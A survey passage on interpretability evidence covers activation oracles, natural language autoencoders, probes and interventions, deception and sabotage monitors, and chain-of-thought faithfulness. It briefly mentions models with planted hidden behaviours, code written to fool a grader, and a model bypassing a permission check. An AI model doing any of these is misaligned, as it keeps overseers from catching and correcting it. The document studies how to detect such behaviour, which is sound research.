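An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them. Researchers train it on activations from texts, using questions they already know the answers to, such as what the text was about or which words came next. It can then answer new questions, such as whether the other model is trying to hide something.

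Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, introduced in May 2026, need no such answers. One language model, $D$, writes a description of an activation, and a second, $R$, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for making

$$\lVert h - R(D(h))\rVert^2$$

small. This is the first term of the SAE's loss, with a passage of text in place of the list of feature strengths. The describer learns by reinforcement learning, because gradients can't pass through written words.

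Neither objective refers to what the later layers do with the activation. A fluent describer can also add details that the activation doesn't encode, much as the tuned lens skipped ahead from "Mars" to "red". On a question about the planet's colour, an activation might encode only Mars, but the describer might still write that the model is thinking of a red planet. The second model can rebuild the activation as easily from "Mars, the red planet" as from "Mars", so the loss is the same and training doesn't discourage the extra detail. A language model can make far more elaborate inferences than a linear map can, and they will usually sound plausible because they fit the context.

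An oracle's answer can also be a guess from context. If the activation encodes that the text is a murder mystery, the oracle can answer that somebody is lying without detecting any representation of lying.

The autoencoder's second half makes a direct test possible. A researcher can change "red" to "blue" in the description, rebuild an activation from each version, and add the difference between them to the original activation. If the model then answers "blue", the described concept has at least some influence when written in this way. It would be more convincing if changing "Mars" to "Neptune" in the description's earlier step changed the answer to "blue", because in the first test the rebuilt direction for "blue" might simply promote the word.

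Both tools had helped investigators in auditing games, in which researchers fine-tune a model to have a hidden behaviour and others try to discover it. The researchers can check the investigators' findings because they planted the behaviour themselves, but this check isn't available for behaviour that arises by itself.

### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a substitute called CHIVE. It first collects 30 responses from a model to each of many prompts. A second model looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses, then runs 5 to 15 experiments to explain it, each time editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Gemma made a coding error in a function that generates random numbers, and the proposed cause was misleading parameter names. If that is correct, renaming the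 parameters should prevent the error, which CHIVE can check by running the edited prompt.

The system also writes an explanation of each behaviour, which the researchers don't treat as ground truth because it may be incomplete or wrong. They use only the measured outcomes, so they don't have to decide what the model was "really" thinking.

They then gave an agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, the transcript, the behaviour and one proposed edit, and asked it to estimate the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also make five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE. None of these agents predicted the outcomes better than an agent that had only the transcript. This held for two target models and three families of predicting agents, and it remained true after considerable effort to get the agents to use the tools better.

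The tools sometimes helped. On the coding error, the autoencoder described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed the agent towards the parameter names. But other outputs cancelled these gains by leaving out the relevant information or misleading the agent. Most outputs mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the agent could already see. They almost never stated that one caused the other, so the agent had to guess the connection from thousands of tokens of loosely related description.

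#### What remains open

This result is about tools and agents together, on one kind of question. An accurate description of a concept the model uses might not help predict the effect of a particular edit, especially if the transcript already makes the answer fairly clear. Editing a prompt also changes many activations at once, so the outcomes can't show whether the model used the specific concept that a description names. To test that, the researchers would have to intervene on the activations the tools had read.

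Most of the behaviours were also simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in short stories. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, might have clearer internal representations. They add that failing on simple, checkable cases is not encouraging for harder ones.

Anthropic uses these tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes on new models. It mostly uses them to support claims about what a model believed, such as that it saw its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. Detecting such a state can be useful even if nobody knows its effects. But the claim is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it seen the bypass as illegitimate, and a description of its activations is weak evidence for that. One could test this by rewriting the prompt to plainly forbid the bypass, although it is hard to do so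 without changing anything else. Most of these case studies also don't compare the tools' findings with what a reader could infer from the transcript alone, so it is hard to know how much the tools added.

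## Which interpretability claims the mismatches undermine

Suppose a probe can predict from a model's activations whether the statement the model is about to write is false. This result might be taken to support four claims, each of which needs evidence that the previous one doesn't provide: that the model represents falsehood, that it uses this representation to determine what it writes, that it does so along the probe's direction, and that the probe therefore explains why the model writes falsehoods. The mismatches between readouts and interventions undermine different claims in this list.

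### From decodable to explained

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is decodable | The readout works on new examples | A large probe memorises arbitrary labels for words |
| The model represents it | The readout beats the same readout on an untrained network, and tracks this concept instead of a correlated one | A date probe works on a network with random weights |
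| The model uses it for the task | Swapping the concept's value changes the output as predicted | A digit-extracting network holds a quotient that its output ignores |
| The model uses it along the direction found | The swap still works when restricted to that direction | Removing a date probe's directions barely affects Gemma's answers |
| The readout explains the behaviour | The concept accounts for most of the behaviour, by a route the model normally takes | A swap in GPT-2 works through a normally dormant direction |

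Under Harding's definition, a model represents a concept only if it uses the information it carries about that concept. In a weaker sense, a model represents a concept if training has given it activations that track that concept in particular. Even this weaker claim can be wrong, because a probe's training labels often fit several concepts, and the activations it finds may track a different one.

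*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives an example of how a low probe score can be misread. If researchers train a truth probe only on texts in which the model follows its instructions and the instructions call for the true answer, the labels for "true" and "what the instructions call for" are identical, so a truth probe and an instructed-answer probe are the same probe. The labels differ only when the instructions call for a false answer, as in deceptive texts, and there they are opposite. The usual score for a probe, the AUROC, is the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Reversing every label turns a score of $s$ into $1-s$, so if this probe scores 0.37 for truth on deceptive texts, it must score 0.63 for the instructed answer. The low truth score therefore doesn't show that the model has stopped representing the truth, because the researchers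 may have misnamed what the probe detects.

Showing that a model uses a concept requires an intervention, and the result holds only for the task tested. If swapping a whole activation changes the model's behaviour, that still doesn't show which direction in the activation matters. Even if the probe's own direction has an effect, it may leave most of the behaviour unexplained, as the truth probe's direction did in Gemma.

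### When an intervention has no effect

A model may still use a concept even if ablating it doesn't change the model's output. The ablation may have missed the direction or position that matters, or later layers may have compensated. A null result is stronger evidence if the researcher has shown that the same kind of intervention works on a concept the model does use.

The same caution applies to probes that fail. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* used a made-up reasoning task in which Qwen3.5-4B discusses several candidates before choosing one. A small probe at the token just before a wrong candidate's name identified that name with 97% accuracy. The researchers later let the model reason at length and trained a more elaborate probe, which combined activations from the whole text so far. Most of these probes for the next name did not get better at predicting it, even on their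 training data. Their failure does not show that the model had no information about the word it was about to write.

### Four kinds of claim

How much the mismatches matter depends on the claim. A detection claim is that a readout predicts some behaviour. An explanation claim is that the concept identified by the readout causes the behaviour. A control claim is that changing the concept's representation changes the behaviour as intended. Researchers also sometimes claim that a model contains knowledge that does not appear in its output.

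#### Detection

A probe can be a good monitor even if the model never uses the probe's direction, because detection needs only a correlation. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes for falsehood beat other monitors at detecting sabotage in two of the three largest models tested. One type of probe scored 0.98 at recognising politically motivated falsehoods, where 0.5 is chance. All the probes did much worse on the smallest model in each family. None of these results depends on whether the models use the probes' directions.

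The usual reply is that a correlate may stop tracking the behaviour when conditions change. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes performed poorly on long contexts and multi-turn conversations. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), standard probes trained on one set of maths problems scored 63 out of 100 on another set with the same model, where chance is 50. Describing each activation by its relation to a set of reference examples raised the score to 75.

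The model may change too. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a study in which further training lowered deception probes' average score on new domains to 0.376, even though the training did not optimise against the probes. Other probes hold up well when the prompts change. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested probes that detect when a model loses track of which fact in a prompt belongs to which entity. Without retraining, they detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models when the vocabulary, the surrounding prose or the amount of interfering material changed, and in five of the six when two of these changed together.

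Causal evidence gives some reason to expect a monitor to work as long as the model produces the behaviour in the same way. It does not guarantee that the monitor will keep working, because further training can change which directions the model uses. Without causal evidence, the only evidence for a probe's reliability is its record under conditions like those in which people will use it.

For deception, even a detector's track record is hard to establish. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. People can label a toxic sentence by reading it, but a false statement is strategic deception only if the model is trying to mislead. Researchers therefore have to explain the model's behaviour before they can score the detector, so the argument that a readout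 only needs to correlate with what it detects is much stronger for toxicity than for deception.

#### Explanation and control

The mismatches undermine explanation claims most, because those claims depend on every conclusion in the table. Control claims depend on fewer of them, since a steering vector may do what its user wants even if it acts through a route the model doesn't normally take. But the vector has to work reliably and leave other behaviour unchanged, and the *AxBench* results showed that high probe accuracy doesn't ensure this.

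#### Knowing without saying

The claim that a model knows something it does not say requires at least that its activations hold the right information in a form the model can use, and that its output fails to reflect that information. A probe alone cannot show that the information is usable, because it may combine clues that the model never combines. *ChainSearch* (2026) raises a similar objection to claims that reasoning models know when they are right. Some of those claims rest on stopping the model early when a probe classifies its answer as correct. Stopping early shortens the output but doesn't test whether the model uses the information the probe detects, and on public maths problems the probe may partly be detecting memorised answers.

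In *Legible Failures*, when a probe's reading disagreed with the model's answer, the researchers pushed the activation towards the value the probe had read. This raised accuracy in all eight models without using the correct answers. The activations therefore held information that could correct the output, and later layers could use it once it was strengthened, though they may ignore it at its normal strength. "The model holds the information but fails to use it" describes this better than "the model knows", which suggests that the model could have given the right answer but didn't.

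### Is early reasoning just for show?

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied whether two large ones, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, already had their final answer while they were still apparently working it out. At successive points in the reasoning, they compared three ways to predict the answer:

- A probe combined the activations from all the text so far.
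- Forced answering cut the reasoning short and made the model choose an answer.
- A second language model read the text so far and reported which answer, if any, the first had settled on.

On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test that mostly requires recall, the best probes were right 88% of the time, averaged over the whole course of the reasoning. Forced answers were also well above chance from the start, while the model reading the text lagged behind. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually.

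Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model continues to deliberate in writing without revealing an answer it is already confident of. In *Reasoning Theater*, a shorter account from Goodfire, the company where most of them work, they say they aren't accusing the model of deception. They measure performativity by how differently the accuracy of the probe and of the text reader changes as the reasoning proceeds. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, a much smaller difference between the benchmarks. The measure compares slopes, so a model that had its answer from the start and never revealed it would oddly score zero, because both lines would be flat.

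Forced answering is good evidence that the model could have answered many MMLU questions without its written reasoning. It doesn't test whether the reasoning affects the answer, because a model, like a person, may have an answer in mind and still change it after working through the problem. These results are often read as dismissing the written reasoning, without distinguishing whether it is unnecessary or has no effect.

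#### Arithmetic that needs the steps

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. They asked nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters to solve problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?" by writing out the steps, first finding that B is 5 and then that A is 6. On problems of this form, linear probes could identify the final answer at most 26% of the time before the reasoning began, but at least 93% of the time during it.

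They then swapped activations between problems in Qwen2.5-7B, a few layers and one equation at a time. Swaps in the written steps often made the model give the other problem's answer, while swaps in the original question had little effect. The answer depended mainly on the last few steps, and each step depended mainly on the one before it.

The swaps are less decisive than they seem, because Kudo and colleagues kept the written text fixed. Even after they swapped activations at the original question, the model could still read "A = 1 + 5" just before the answer. A model that had worked out the answer in advance might still have added these two numbers. Similarly, *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that models reading a finished chain of reasoning for an ordinary maths word problem rely mostly on the answer stated in it. Kudo and colleagues' stronger evidence against an early answer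 is therefore that their probes failed to recover one before the reasoning.

A failed probe is weak evidence that information is absent. Boppana and colleagues found that probes on single tokens were right at most 32% of the time on questions with four options, while their attention probes did very well. But Kudo and colleagues could train a separate probe for each position because their problems all had the same layout, and this should make linear probes work better. In a test that doesn't use probes, *The Last Word Often Wins* also found that cutting the reasoning short after its first step gave the right answer in fewer than 5% of the cases that the model eventually got right.

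#### An early answer that reasoning can change

A third study, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), connects the two. Cox and colleagues gave yes-or-no questions to five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and probed the last token before the reasoning. They also replaced the reasoning with either an ellipsis or a version edited to imply the wrong answer.

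| Task | Probe score before the reasoning | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On anachronisms, a probe could read the answer almost perfectly before the models wrote their reasoning, and the models rarely needed that reasoning. Yet misleading reasoning reversed most of their answers. This refutes the inference that reasoning has no effect when the answer can be read early. Because another model generated the misleading text, the result doesn't show how often a model's own reasoning changes its answer.

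The task seems to matter more than the size of the model. Boppana and colleagues found that early answers were less readable in smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, but in Cox and colleagues' study, probes on even a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.99 on anachronisms and 0.71 on logical deduction. Recall questions and familiar judgements need little computation, while a chain of additions must be done in order.

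#### Does the early answer have any effect?

Cox and colleagues also steered along the probe's direction while the models reasoned. This flipped answers more often than equally strong steering in random orthogonal directions. Some models generated false claims to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. But the steering continued while the models wrote their final answers, so it may partly have pushed them directly towards "yes" or "no".

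In *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), the early decision was whether to call an external tool. The effects of steering this decision before and during the reasoning would be hard to separate in the same way, but steering did change behaviour in 7 to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test, and the written reasoning often justified the change. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) removed the direction for the answer token, which changed whether the model was right in up to 55% of cases. This is weaker evidence about an early decision, because removing a token's direction may simply make that token harder to produce.

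Steering barely worked on GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller relative of one of Boppana and colleagues' models, although a probe for anachronisms still scored above 0.9. Cox and colleagues speculate that reasoning models depend less on an early answer and more on the text they write. That would count against the idea that the models' reasoning is for show, but a failed steering experiment can't establish this explanation.

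There is also some doubt about what answer probes detect. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, just before a wrong candidate's name, the probe for the final answer scored 22%, close to chance, while the probe for the next name scored 97%. Near the end of the reasoning, the final-answer probe was at chance sixteen tokens before the model wrote the answer and reached 86% one token before. Such a probe detects what the model is about to write. But for Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, a probe like Boppana and colleagues' decoded the final answer much more easily than the next option mentioned. On questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%, so it was not just solving the questions itself.

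The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Large models can often answer easy questions before they have written much reasoning, but they usually can't do this for multi-step arithmetic. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports an intermediate case, in which models often settle on an answer in a single step partway through their reasoning, and later steps leave its probability unchanged. These results don't rule out that the reasoning on easy questions could have changed the answer. To test that, researchers could take the MMLU questions on which DeepSeek-R1's early probe is most confident, insert a plausible mistake into the reasoning, and measure how often the final answer changes to match the mistake.

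Boppana and colleagues' practical result doesn't depend on whether DeepSeek-R1 causally uses what the probe detects. Stopping the model once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the accuracy.

### Proposed standards of evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causality in interpretability, want researchers to match their claims to a hierarchy of causal questions due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

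- An associational question asks whether some activations predict refusal.
- An interventional question asks whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses.
- A counterfactual question takes one prompt on which the model complied and asks which change to its activations would have made it refuse.

Evidence at one level doesn't by itself support a claim at a higher level. A probe can show that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the model computes refusal there. Steering can show that a direction affects refusal on the prompts tested, but not that the direction is the only mechanism or that steering will work on new kinds of prompt. Joshi and colleagues also warn against treating a sufficient component as a necessary one.

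Interventions and counterfactuals are less distinct for a neural network than for a patient in a drug trial. A doctor can't give the same patient both the drug and a placebo at the same moment, but a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed and see what it would have done. The difficulty is knowing whether the change altered only the intended concept and whether the result will hold on other prompts. In its ICML abstract, *Position* describes counterfactuals as predictions about unseen examples, which is closer to the problem of whether a result holds on other prompts.

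Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers. In about half, the wording could suggest a higher level of evidence than the method provides. This result is best read as a measure of how easily a reader could take the wording too strongly, not of how many findings are wrong. The researchers coded "encodes" as a claim at the highest level, although many in the field use the word to mean only that a probe can read something. They also ignored hedges such as "may". A language model did the initial coding, and when seven models classified the claims independently, their agreement on the level of each claim was only moderate ($\alpha = 0.56$, where 1 is perfect agreement).

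Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, a separate paper on assumptions behind causal claims, focus on what makes an intervention's result evidence for the proposed mechanism. For example, a successful patch supports a claim about a circuit only if the patch did not activate a dormant route. They call such conditions identification assumptions and want every paper with a causal claim to follow five steps:

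1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. Name the strategy that is supposed to establish the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section.
4. Test each core assumption, analyse what happens if it fails, or say what would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

Lin and Liu support this with an audit of 30 papers. Between 19 and 26 of them, depending on how strictly one counts, used a measure such as faithfulness in place of an argument that the proposed mechanism was the cause. The coders found no dedicated section on identification assumptions in any of the 30, but they saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which would not include such a section even if the paper had one. A smaller audit that also searched the main texts of ten papers is better evidence. It found no dedicated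 section either, but six papers discussed some of their assumptions. One person coded these ten papers, which Lin and Liu had picked by hand.

Lin and Liu's proposal that papers state their assumptions doesn't depend on the exact counts. Under it, Wang and colleagues would have had to state that their account of indirect object identification in GPT-2 assumed patching did not open a parallel pathway, and readers would have known to test that. But listing assumptions can't replace testing them. Makelov and colleagues found the subspace illusion by checking this one. Lin and Liu also ask for possible refutations because they worry that authors might copy in standard paragraphs.

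### Readouts as a source of hypotheses

Pragmatists reply that a method can be useful without establishing a mechanism. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and others would judge interpretability by success on well-chosen tasks that stand in for an ultimate goal. A readout can also suggest an experiment that researchers would not otherwise have tried. When the Jacobian lens listed "spider", for example, researchers could test the list by swapping in "ant".

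This is a strong defence of readouts for exploration, and Joshi and colleagues largely accept it. They object to treating success on a test task as grounds for confidence about a different situation. A method may succeed on the test for a reason that doesn't apply elsewhere, and knowing why it succeeded helps to predict when it will fail. The pragmatists can answer that testing the method in the new situation is often easier than finding out why it worked. That is true when people can recognise failures there, but the answer is much less helpful for something like deception, where reliable labels are lacking.

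The usefulness of readouts for generating hypotheses also needs measuring. A readout that lists many plausible concepts can waste more time on false leads than it saves, especially if the same ideas are obvious from the text. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, interpretability tools gave no advantage over the transcript alone.
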